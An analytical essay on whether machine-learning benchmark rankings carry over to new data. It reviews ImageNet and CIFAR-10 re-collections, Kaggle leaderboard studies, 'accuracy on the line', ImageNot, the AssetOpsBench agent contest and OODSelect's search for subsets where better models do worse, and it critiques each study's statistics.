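By 2019, researchers had tuned their models for almost a decade against the same images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt both tests to check whether the progress was real. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from a similar period from Flickr, the original source. Crowd workers followed the original instructions to pick out the photographs that showed each class, and the team chose 10,000 that workers had accepted about as often as the old images. For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 new pictures from the same parent collection. It then ran more than 65 ImageNet models and more than 30 CIFAR-10 models on the new images.

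Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order barely changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
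| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (before deep learning) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The top-ranked model changed, but PNASNet, the old leader, was only 0.4 points ahead of the new leader on the old test, and the two tie to the first decimal on the new test. Choosing PNASNet would therefore have caused no noticeable loss in accuracy.

Why did all the scores fall? In the notation for empirical and expected error, the rise in a model's error splits into three parts:

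$$\hat{R}_{new} - \hat{R}_{old} = (R_{old} - \hat{R}_{old}) + (R_{new} - R_{old}) + (\hat{R}_{new} - R_{new})$$

The last bracket is luck in drawing the new images, and with 10,000 of them it should stay within about one point. The first is overfitting to the old test through repeated use. If that were the main cause, later models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old. They gained more. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.69. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this check would miss an overfitting penalty that was the same for every model. Still, the result leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions, as the most likely main cause.

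"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also reports results on two more test sets drawn from the same pool of Flickr photographs, both with correct labels. When at least 70% of workers had to have accepted each image, accuracy averaged 3.2 points below the original. When the images were those that workers accepted most often, it averaged 2.1 points above, compared with 11.8 points below on the main new test. Small changes in image selection therefore shifted average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the whole range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. A score of 83% on ImageNet evidently depends on the photographs as much as on the model. On all three new test sets, the models' accuracies followed a straight line when plotted against their original accuracies.

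### Does repeated use wear out a test set?

Recht and colleagues could not fully separate overfitting from a change in the data, because the new images differed slightly from the old ones. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, allows a cleaner comparison. Like Netflix, it ranks teams during a contest on one part of the test data (the public part) and picks the winner on another (the private part). It splits the data at random, so both parts come from the same distribution, and a public score well above the private one suggests that a team has fitted its model to the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

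The most detailed analysis covered the 34 contests that used plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private accuracy were close to equal across all submissions, and the organisers of the exception had not split their data at random. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting would do the most harm, two of the four largest contests showed a gap of about one point, and in one of them the private scores were higher. Two further outliers had very little test data: one had 90 public examples, and the other had brain recordings from only seven people. A final check found more gaps too large for chance than expected, especially among the top submissions. However, some of these test sets have over 100,000 examples, so even a trivial gap shows up as statistically significant.

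This removes one objection to leaderboards, but it is weaker evidence about rankings than it may seem. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out rank changes because chance alone can reorder entrants when many have nearly equal scores. In *MS MARCO* (2021), an analysis of a search-engine benchmark, the system that led on 5,793 public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on 45 private queries, depending on the metric.

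*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of fifteen years of contests, warns more strongly that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. It relies partly on plots of the contests with the largest average gaps. These show that overfitting happens, but the 2019 survey is better evidence of how often. The risk probably depends on how often people use a test relative to its size. One of the big Kaggle contests in the survey drew 24,532 submissions on 59,657 public examples, less than one submission for every two examples. By contrast, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC-AGI had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, or about 100 scores per task. The organisers acknowledged the risk.

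### Accuracy on the line

Whether better models also appear more robust on the re-collected tests depends on whether we compare the accuracy they lost or the relative increase in their error rates. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the weakest model in the published summary lost 12.5. But the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's less than doubled.

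The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Going from 84.1% to 97.7% therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 84.1%, which makes some allowance for how hard the last few points are to gain. On this scale, both CIFAR-10 models lost 0.45, and the six ImageNet models in the table, including Fisher vectors, lost between 0.31 and 0.36. So each new test was harder by nearly the same amount for all the models, from a pre-2012 method to the best network of 2018. The better models look more robust mostly because losses are counted in percentage points.

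Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could come about. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and each model has a skill *s*. The model gets an image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). Averaging over the images gives an accuracy *a* with

$$\Phi^{-1}(a) = \frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

A harder test has a larger μ. If the spread of difficulty stays the same, every model moves down by the same amount and the order can't change. They warn against taking this as the true explanation, but it shows one way the order can stay stable, which requires a single number to describe each model's skill. A single number could not describe the skill of each of the bank's two speech-recognition models, because they swap places when the share of accented calls grows.

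In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy against its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on probit-scaled axes. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

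| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second re-collection of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The re-collected ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

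More training data of the same kind, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports the same pattern for text. On SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, models lost a lot of accuracy on passages from other kinds of sources, but the losses were uniform and the ranking often stayed the same.

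An R² of 0.996 is less reassuring than it sounds for someone choosing among the top models. The ImageNet models in the 2019 study ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy, and models that far apart are easy to rank. The top four were within half a point of each other, so even a line that fits almost perfectly can predict the wrong winner.

One exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a model has to detect breast cancer. Its OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The ranking was close to useless for predicting accuracy at the new hospital, and this is the paper's most relevant result for a hospital buying a model.

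Why would a line appear in one case and not in another? Miller and colleagues prove a result for an idealised problem with two classes, each a round cloud of points in *d* dimensions with spread σ. The new data multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and pushes the centres a distance β in a random direction. Then, for any linear classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

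$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(a_{OOD}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{ID})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as *d* grows, because in many dimensions a random shift is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on. The models stay on the line because the change in the data is unrelated to how they work. The guarantee no longer holds if someone who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. The chest drain in the pneumothorax films is close to that case, because a model may have learned to use the drain, which is what differs between treated and untreated patients.

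How the noise varies across pixels also matters. Adding independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures gave an R² of only 0.44, but Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the pictures, meaning its pixels varied together in the same way, gave 0.93, as the theory predicts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that higher ID accuracy can even go with lower OOD accuracy when the training labels contain errors and the inputs contain many irrelevant features.

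### ImageNot and Hardt's case for rankings

In all these tests, models trained on one dataset classified similar pictures from somewhere else. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether the field would have reached the same conclusions about which architectures were better if it had spent the 2010s competing on a different dataset. They built one the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, and made it as different as they could in other respects. The classes are different and arbitrary. A program chose the images from a web crawl by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, without any human checking. Another network correctly identified which of the two datasets a picture came from 97% of the time.

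The researchers then trained nine landmark architectures, ranging from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, from scratch on the new dataset, ImageNot. They gave every architecture the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, to avoid nudging the results towards the known ranking. The best accuracy was about 60%, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but the nine architectures ranked in the same order. There are 362,880 ways to order nine items, so an identical order is very unlikely to arise by chance. The best architecture was also about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the correlation between the relative improvements across all nine was 0.99.

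The ranking that carried over here was of designs, each trained afresh on the new data. This supports adopting an architecture because it won on ImageNet. It is not evidence about what happens when a company buys a finished model and runs it on its own photographs, the situation Recht and Miller studied. The nine designs were also milestones, mostly well separated in accuracy, although Salaudeen and Hardt included a few near-ties. When the two researchers blurred, cropped and otherwise altered the test images, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet, the previous leader, on both datasets. They also acknowledge earlier work in which rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older datasets.

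They conclude that a benchmark should mainly produce robust rankings, and that accuracy figures are secondary. In his 2025 book on benchmarks, Hardt makes this a general principle, since rankings can carry over to new data but scores rarely do. I find no serious counterexample among the re-collected test sets of the ImageNet era.

 

Hardt himself doubts that the principle extends to language models, for two reasons. In the ImageNet contests everyone trained on the same data, so a higher score reflected a better method. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so a model may lead only because more of its data resembled the test. One remedy, train-before-test, trains every model on the same task data before scoring it. Language benchmarks also combine many tasks, and the overall ranking depends on how they are combined, much as the winner of an election can depend on the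 voting system.

### The AssetOpsBench contest

*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a position paper from June (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2025 contest for AI agents as evidence that agent rankings do not transfer. The contest used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, such as working out which of a chiller's possible faults its sensors could detect. The rank correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 for planning, with 20 teams, and -0.13 for execution, with 13.

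*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), the contest's own report, gives the same two figures, but an appendix gives 0.62 for planning. The p-value given with it would fit the 11 teams in the final ranking, so the two planning figures may cover different groups of teams. Every team had to use the same language model, Llama-3-70B. In the planning track, teams could change the prompts that produce a plan, and in the execution track they could change the program that carries it out. The contest therefore compared scaffolds, and it can't show whether a ranking of language models would carry over to new data.

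With so few teams, a correlation is very imprecise. A standard approximation for the 95% interval around a correlation *r* from *n* teams is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For planning this gives about 0.36 to 0.87, so the public order did carry over to some extent. For execution it gives -0.64 to 0.45, the same interval the position paper reports, so the true correlation could be moderately positive, zero or strongly negative. The organisers would have needed almost 100 teams to narrow a result near zero to plus or minus 0.2. The contest report goes too far when it concludes that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance".

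The scores were also imprecise. The public score came from 11 scenarios and the hidden score from 11 others, so each scenario was worth 9.1 points. A system that succeeds 55% of the time would have a standard error of 15 points on such a test, which is enough noise that it would reorder a ranking even if nothing about the tasks had changed. The 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. The public leader fell from 72.7 to 45.5 because it completed five scenarios instead of eight, and two teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6 by completing two more.

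The hidden scenarios differ little from the public ones. They mostly involve the same chillers, according to the report's list, although the report describes them as coming from unseen kinds of equipment. For example, one public task is to summarise a machine's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart covers the first week of June. Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation for the execution result than a failure to cope with new conditions.

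The contest is better evidence about how weights affect rankings. The organisers meant 10% of the score to come from a measure of how closely answers matched in meaning. They left this measure on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it contributed at most 0.05 points. Either putting it on the same scale or giving the two tracks equal weight would have swapped first and second place. The official winner came first in 44% of 80 variants of the scoring rule.

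### Judging a leaderboard by its predictions

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* concedes that the execution result is only suggestive. Its main proposal doesn't depend on that result. Patel and colleagues want the field to judge a leaderboard by its predictive validity, the correlation between models' ranks on the leaderboard and their ranks on data from outside it. They describe three ways to measure this, in order of severity:

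- Hold back a random part of the benchmark and check whether the ranking on the rest predicts the ranking on that part.
- Rank agents on all but one kind of equipment and test them on the kind left out, for example hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the tasks without changing their meaning, rename the machines, shift the dates or add irrelevant details.

They also say they would accept that rankings transfer well enough, and that their concern is moot, if, for example, the rank correlation is 0.85 or higher on at least two of the three tests. They have not yet run the tests.

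This is a sensible way to turn the dispute into a measurement, but the threshold needs to account for noise. In a benchmark with 11 scenarios, agreement between rankings could easily fall below 0.85 even on a random split. The random split would be more useful as a baseline. If rankings agree at 0.80 between random parts of a benchmark and at 0.75 between chillers and pumps, the change of equipment has reduced agreement only slightly, whereas a fall to 0.30 would be a large reduction.

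They also propose a score for ranking individual agents:

$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar{Y}_c - \beta\,\sigma_{c} - \gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}_c$$

Here *Ȳ* is the agent's average score, σ measures how much its rank varies between the OOD tests, and IQR is the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of its scores on individual scenarios. The weights α, β and γ have not been chosen. If scenarios are scored only as pass or fail, an agent that passes 70% of them has an IQR of 1 and one that passes 80% has an IQR of 0, so the last term would make an agent's score jump as its pass rate rose past 75%. The score would need more work before anyone could use it to rank agents.

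The paper also misreads an important piece of earlier evidence. It cites Recht and colleagues as finding that rankings do not hold under a modest change in the data, but they found that accuracy fell while the ranks were almost exactly preserved. Some of its other examples also show a drop in scores rather than a change in ranking. In one study it cites, the pass rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, which is a large drop but no evidence that a different agent would have come first. A more relevant study it cites compared agents on six benchmarks and found rank correlations between benchmarks of 0.32 to 0.85. These are far lower than in the ImageNet results, but the six benchmarks tested different tasks, so their rankings should not be expected to agree as closely as those from an original test set and a re-collected version of it.

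### Choosing a model and knowing when it will fail

When models keep their order on new data, a leaderboard helps in choosing between them. PNASNet, at the top of the old ImageNet ranking, was also one of the best models on the new images. Going by its old score, it should have made about 1,710 mistakes in 10,000 photographs, but it made 2,780. Anyone who used the leaderboard to decide whether a classifier was good enough to use without a human check would have been misled.

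Once somebody has tested a range of models on the new data, a line fitted to their scores on both test sets can predict another model's new score well from its leaderboard score. But this requires labelled examples from the new setting, and the line is different for every change of setting. A hospital without such examples cannot tell whether its data will behave like the re-collected ImageNet or like Camelyon17.

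Even an accurate forecast of the new average would not show which cases the models get wrong. A ranking can stay stable when every model fails on the same cases, and may be stable partly because of those shared failures. Recht and colleagues noticed that the CIFAR-10 networks shared many of their errors, and Miller proves that this kind of similarity helps protect a test set against overfitting, but it does not protect users. If every chest X-ray model relies on the drain used to treat a collapsed lung, their order could carry over perfectly to a clinic full of untreated patients, where every model would miss collapsed lungs. Miller's thesis opens with deployed systems that failed while benchmark scores kept rising, such as pneumonia detectors that failed at a second hospital.

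The vertical axis of these plots shows average accuracy on out-of-distribution data. Using a search method called OODSelect, researchers have since found large subsets of out-of-distribution data on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

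## Can a stable ranking hide cases on which higher-ranked models do worse?

It can. Suppose model A reads 90% of chest X-rays correctly at the hospital that supplied its training data, and model B reads 85%. At a second hospital, the films fall into two groups. On the first, which makes up 70% of the films, A reads 82% correctly and B reads 85%. On the other 30%, A reads 90% correctly and B reads 75%. A's overall accuracy at the second hospital is 0.7 × 82 + 0.3 × 90 = 84.4%, and B's is 82.0%. A still ranks first, although it does worse than B on the larger group.

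Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases among real models in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They use the term "accuracy on the inverse line" for a pattern in which, across many models, higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen, the lead author, had earlier built ImageNot with Hardt, so his work has provided evidence for both sides of this dispute.

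### How OODSelect works

Most of the test sets came from two suites that dominate research on domain generalisation, which aims to train models that perform well on data from sources they have never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the first, DomainBed, which combines seven image datasets, each drawn from several sources. One of them, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The second suite, WILDS, collects datasets with changes of source that arise in practice. It includes Camelyon17, whose training images come from three hospitals (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025). Salaudeen and colleagues added chest X-rays, with four public collections for training and a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, as the new hospital. The task was to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormal finding.

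For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 models, and recorded in a matrix *Z* whether each model got each OOD example right. The matrix for chest X-rays has 1,800 rows, one per model, and 71,433 columns, one per film. If *s<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for the examples in a subset and 0 for the rest, model *i* has this accuracy on the subset:

$$a_i(s) = \frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\, s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

OODSelect searches for the subset of a chosen size *S* on which this accuracy falls most consistently as ID accuracy rises. It minimises

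$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\Phi^{-1}(a_{ID}),\ \Phi^{-1}(a(s))\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where corr is Pearson's correlation, which runs from 1 for points on a rising straight line to -1 for points on a falling one, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. Nobody could try every subset, so the program lets each *s<sub>j</sub>* take any value between 0 and 1 and improves the whole selection in small steps. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The models and their ID scores stay fixed throughout.

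A search over 71,433 films would find some reversal by luck alone. To guard against this, the team randomly split the models, using 60% to choose the subset, 20% to choose the search settings, and the remaining 20% to measure the reported correlations. If the better models in the first group did worse on a film only by chance, there is no reason to expect the same pattern in the last group.

### Results on seven test sets

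The team counted a correlation below -0.3 as an inverse line. The table gives the largest tested subset that met this standard, followed by Pearson's correlation and then Spearman's rank correlation.

| OOD test set | Examples | All examples | Largest inverse subset | On that subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 55,000 (77%) | -0.46 / -0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 25,000 (47%) | -0.96 / -0.73 |
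| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 / 0.48 | 60,000 (41%) | -0.62 / +0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 800 (30%) | -0.33 / -0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 35,000 (27%) | -0.54 / -0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 0.89 / 0.60 | 1,500 (25%) | -0.40 / -0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 / 0.67 | 250 (6%) | -0.30 / +0.35 |

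For the 55,000 chest X-rays, the paper also plots a correlation of -0.60, compared with 0.86 for the full set. The table gives -0.46 with a stated standard error of 0.14, so the two figures agree on little more than the direction. Smaller subsets gave stronger reversals. Pearson's correlation was -0.77 on 1,000 wildlife photographs, and both correlations were -0.99 on 30,000 chest X-rays, which means the order of the test models was almost exactly reversed.

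Pearson and Spearman correlations often disagree, because a handful of very weak or very strong models can make Pearson's high or low, whereas Spearman's uses only the models' order. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions hold with either. That is true of the chest X-rays and the comments. On the listed subsets for PACS and hospital 5, however, the rank correlation is positive, so higher-ranked models still tended to do better. (A smaller subset from hospital 5, with 15,000 images, did reach -0.71.) On the full hospital 5 test set, the models' accuracies lie fairly close to a line, with a Pearson correlation of 0.80, but their ranks agree only moderately. This fits Miller and colleagues' earlier finding that ID accuracy was a poor guide to which good model would do best at a new hospital.

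### Does the best model fail on three quarters of patients?

In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT News article about the X-ray result, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The experiment does not support that reading of the percentages, because of how a subset's correlation is calculated.

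Let *c<sub>j</sub>* be the covariance between the models' ID accuracy and their success on example *j*. It is positive if the better models tend to get the example right and the weaker ones wrong, and negative in the opposite case. Leaving aside the probit transform, which bends the scale a little, the covariance for a whole subset is just the average over its members:

$$\mathrm{cov}\big(a_{ID},\, a(s)\big) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j s_j\, c_j$$

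If ten images have covariances of -3, -2, -2, -1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6, the better models do worse on the four with negative values. But the lowest eight add up to -3, so a search for the largest inverse subset would return 80% of the data. Images that every model gets right have a covariance of zero, so the search can add any number of them without changing the sign. The 77% for chest X-rays is therefore an upper limit on the share of films on which the better models do worse, and the true share could be much lower. Even the 30,000 films with a correlation of -0.99 may include many that every model reads correctly.

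A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy the better models lose. If the top model scores 80% on a subset and the bottom one 81%, with the others evenly spaced between them, the correlation is close to -1, but the one-point difference would matter to few hospitals. Salaudeen and colleagues note that some models fall to chance or below on the selected wildlife photographs, while all of them stay above chance on the selected Camelyon17 images. A user would need each model's accuracy to know whether a reversal is worth acting on.

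On many thousands of films, models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on average, and the total score hides this. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation, which fits the evidence better than the "is often" in their preprint.

### Ruling out luck, difficulty and bad labels

In one control, the team drew subsets at random. Those with more than a few hundred examples kept the positive correlation of the full set, so reducing the data does not by itself reverse the correlation. In another, the team selected the images least similar to the training images, as measured by CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. The correlations often stayed positive, such as 0.52 for ten PACS images. For ten VLCS images chosen by OODSelect, the correlation was about -0.9.

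Models from the same family could make similar mistakes, so a random split could put models with similar mistakes in both groups. The team therefore repeated the test with each family kept in a single group, for example using ResNets only to choose the subset and vision transformers only to check it. The strength of the correlation changed, but the reversal remained for chest X-rays.

To check whether the selected examples are simply hard or mislabelled, Salaudeen and colleagues took the examples that the models misclassified most often. Accuracy on these generally had a near-zero correlation with ID accuracy, so they argue that OODSelect finds something other than difficulty or label noise. This control is weaker than it looks, because when every model gets an image wrong, their scores on it don't vary and can't correlate with anything. That probably explains the exact zeros reported for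 the 1,000 hardest X-rays. Larger groups of the hardest examples sometimes do show a reversal. For the 2,500 hardest images at hospital 5, the rank correlation was -0.74, whereas OODSelect's subset of that size had +0.26.

Wrong labels are a particular worry because they would also make higher-ranked models appear to do worse. A model that reads 90% of films correctly would score about 10% on films with the wrong label, while one that reads 70% correctly would score 30%. The five X-ray collections also had different annotation guidelines, according to the paper. If the new hospital labels a film normal that the others would have labelled abnormal, the models that best learned the original convention will be marked wrong most often. Those models would still have failed to transfer, but not because they relied on a chest drain or anything else they should have ignored.

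The best evidence against bad labels as the explanation comes from vision-language models, which connect pictures with text and which the team tested without training them on these datasets. On the subsets that OODSelect had chosen, these models' accuracy rose with ID accuracy. The weakest correlations were 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for the wildlife photographs, 0.94 for chest X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17. If most of the selected X-rays had wrong labels, the better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. The reversal seems instead to depend on what the other models learned from their training data, which is what a spurious correlation would predict. The correlation of 1.00 is a little suspicious, though, because models with little skill at reading tissue images could produce it just by differing in how readily they answer "tumour".

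Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are immune to spurious correlations. These models had either trained on neither set, making both out-of-distribution, or seen both online, making both in-distribution. Either way, the experiment does not compare familiar data with unfamiliar data. This is a fair reply, but it also limits the original finding to models trained on the in-distribution data. The finding therefore provides little evidence about large pretrained models that people use without further training.

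### What do the selected examples have in common?

The check on new models leaves a gap because it reuses the same examples. OODSelect returns a list of particular X-rays. When a new patient arrives, the hospital cannot tell whether that patient's X-ray would belong on the list without running a large set of models and knowing the right answer. To close the gap, researchers would need to find a rule that describes the subset and show that the reversal also appears among new X-rays that fit the rule. Until then, the subset is not a slice in the ordinary sense, since its members may not share any known property.

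The paper offers two kinds of evidence that they do share something. First, the team ran the search separately for each subset size, and the resulting subsets overlapped more than expected by chance. This shows that the search is stable, but it would be just as stable if it were finding mislabelled films.

The second is the patients' records. The label "Pleural Other", for conditions of the membrane around the lungs, applied to 61% of all the films and 68% of the selected ones. This seven-point gap understates the difference between the selected films and the rest, because the subset contains most of the data. If the figures refer to the 55,000-film subset, the films left out had a rate of about 38%. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and enlarged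 hearts or central chest cavities. That goes too far, because a subset can contain a higher share of pleural patients without those patients being the ones the models get wrong. Scoring the models on all pleural patients as a separate group would test the claim directly.

The image datasets have no such records, so the team tried automatic descriptions. One model captioned the images, a second proposed differences between the selected images and the ID images, and a third ranked the proposals by how well they fitted. For the wildlife cameras this produced frost, motion blur and glare, which seem plausible. But for VLCS, whose classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, one suggestion was "x-ray or radiographic", and for the PACS sketches it was extreme weather. The researchers concede that the method was inconsistent, but argue that a model may rely on features no person could put into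 words. They cite AI systems that predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray by means nobody has identified. That may well be true, but it makes it hard to check whether the subsets are "semantically coherent" outside the X-ray data.

### Inverse correlations without a search

A reversal can also show up in the full test set. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported one for Camelyon17. The researchers took ten copies of a network, pretrained with different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within almost every copy, models trained for more passes had higher ID accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital.

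The range of ID accuracy was narrow, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers spanned a wider range and showed the pattern more clearly. OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, perhaps because the models had begun to learn patterns that held only in the training hospitals. They also found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets, using ordinary training methods.

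This contradicted a much larger experiment. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) had fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and compared in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy for 172 pairs of datasets. On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy. On others, models with nearly equal ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy, every model failed on the new data, or there was no pattern. They found no pair on which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, and advised developers to keep maximising ID accuracy.

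Teney and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of models. When they kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten copies together, the falling lines disappeared and the plot again showed the pattern Wenzel found, equal ID accuracy with scattered OOD accuracy. The explanation is convincing for Camelyon17 because the comparison uses the same models and changes only which ones are plotted. This is a problem for leaderboards because developers usually submit the version of a model with the highest ID accuracy, so they may never enter a version that would do better on other data.

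A simple calculation shows why extra ID accuracy can cost OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues prove a general result for linear models with stable and spurious features, and the numbers here only illustrate it. Suppose a first clue equals the quantity to predict plus noise with variance 1, everywhere. A second clue equals the same quantity plus noise, but the noise has variance 0.25 in the training data and 9 elsewhere. A model that uses only the first clue has an average squared error of 1 on both. The best model for the training data puts a weight of 0.2 on the first clue and 0.8 on the second, which gives

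$$\text{ID error} = 0.2^2 \times 1 + 0.8^2 \times 0.25 = 0.2, \qquad \text{OOD error} = 0.2^2 \times 1 + 0.8^2 \times 9 = 5.8$$

The second model would win any leaderboard that used in-distribution data but would do far worse in the new setting. A chest drain is a clue of this second kind.

Teney and colleagues admit that it is unclear how often this happens. One of their clearest cases, Waterbirds, is an artificial dataset whose makers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and reversed the usual pairing in the test. Most of the comparisons are also between versions of one model, and a reversal there is not the same as one between entries from different teams. The trade-off is not inevitable, since other researchers have used extra knowledge about tissue images to beat both the best ID and the best OOD results in the study.

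Teney and colleagues suggest informally that the size of the shift determines the pattern, with rising lines for mild shifts, such as the re-collected ImageNet, and falling lines for larger ones. OODSelect complicates this because it finds both patterns within a single test set. Kaplun and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this in CIFAR-10-Neg, a subset of CIFAR images on which better classifiers did worse.

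### Are the benchmarks themselves misspecified?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare algorithms designed to ignore spurious correlations, and found that ordinary training did as well as any of them when they tuned it carefully. One could conclude that spurious correlations are a minor problem. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the benchmarks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

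- A benchmark for robustness to spurious correlations should penalise a model that relies on them.
- It can do so only if those correlations change enough in the test data to do harm.
- When they do change that much, accuracy on the line disappears.
- Most of the leading OOD datasets still show accuracy on the line, so they do not test what they are meant to test.

In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a model trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal. Testing it on more photographs of cows on grass will not reveal this. According to an earlier workshop paper, Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the link between ground and animal has to reverse in the test data, or at least become much weaker.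 Natural disruptions such as a pandemic can produce such data.

The argument is valid, and it explains why a model that came first on DomainBed may deserve no extra trust. But the recommendation to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line needs more support, because the line can also disappear when the labels contain errors, as Sanyal and colleagues showed, or when the new data is so different that every model fails. The absence of a line therefore does not prove that a benchmark tests for spurious correlations. This also applies to OODSelect's subsets, which the team presents as OOD sets that meet the requirement.

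The choice of benchmark also depends on its purpose. Someone testing whether an algorithm can recognise cows without relying on the grass behind them needs photos of cows on sand. A company that will use its classifier on ordinary farms needs a fair sample of farms, and accuracy on the line there would mean that higher-ranked models tend to do better on those farms too. If researchers kept only the benchmarks where rankings break down, they could no longer use them to estimate how often this happens.

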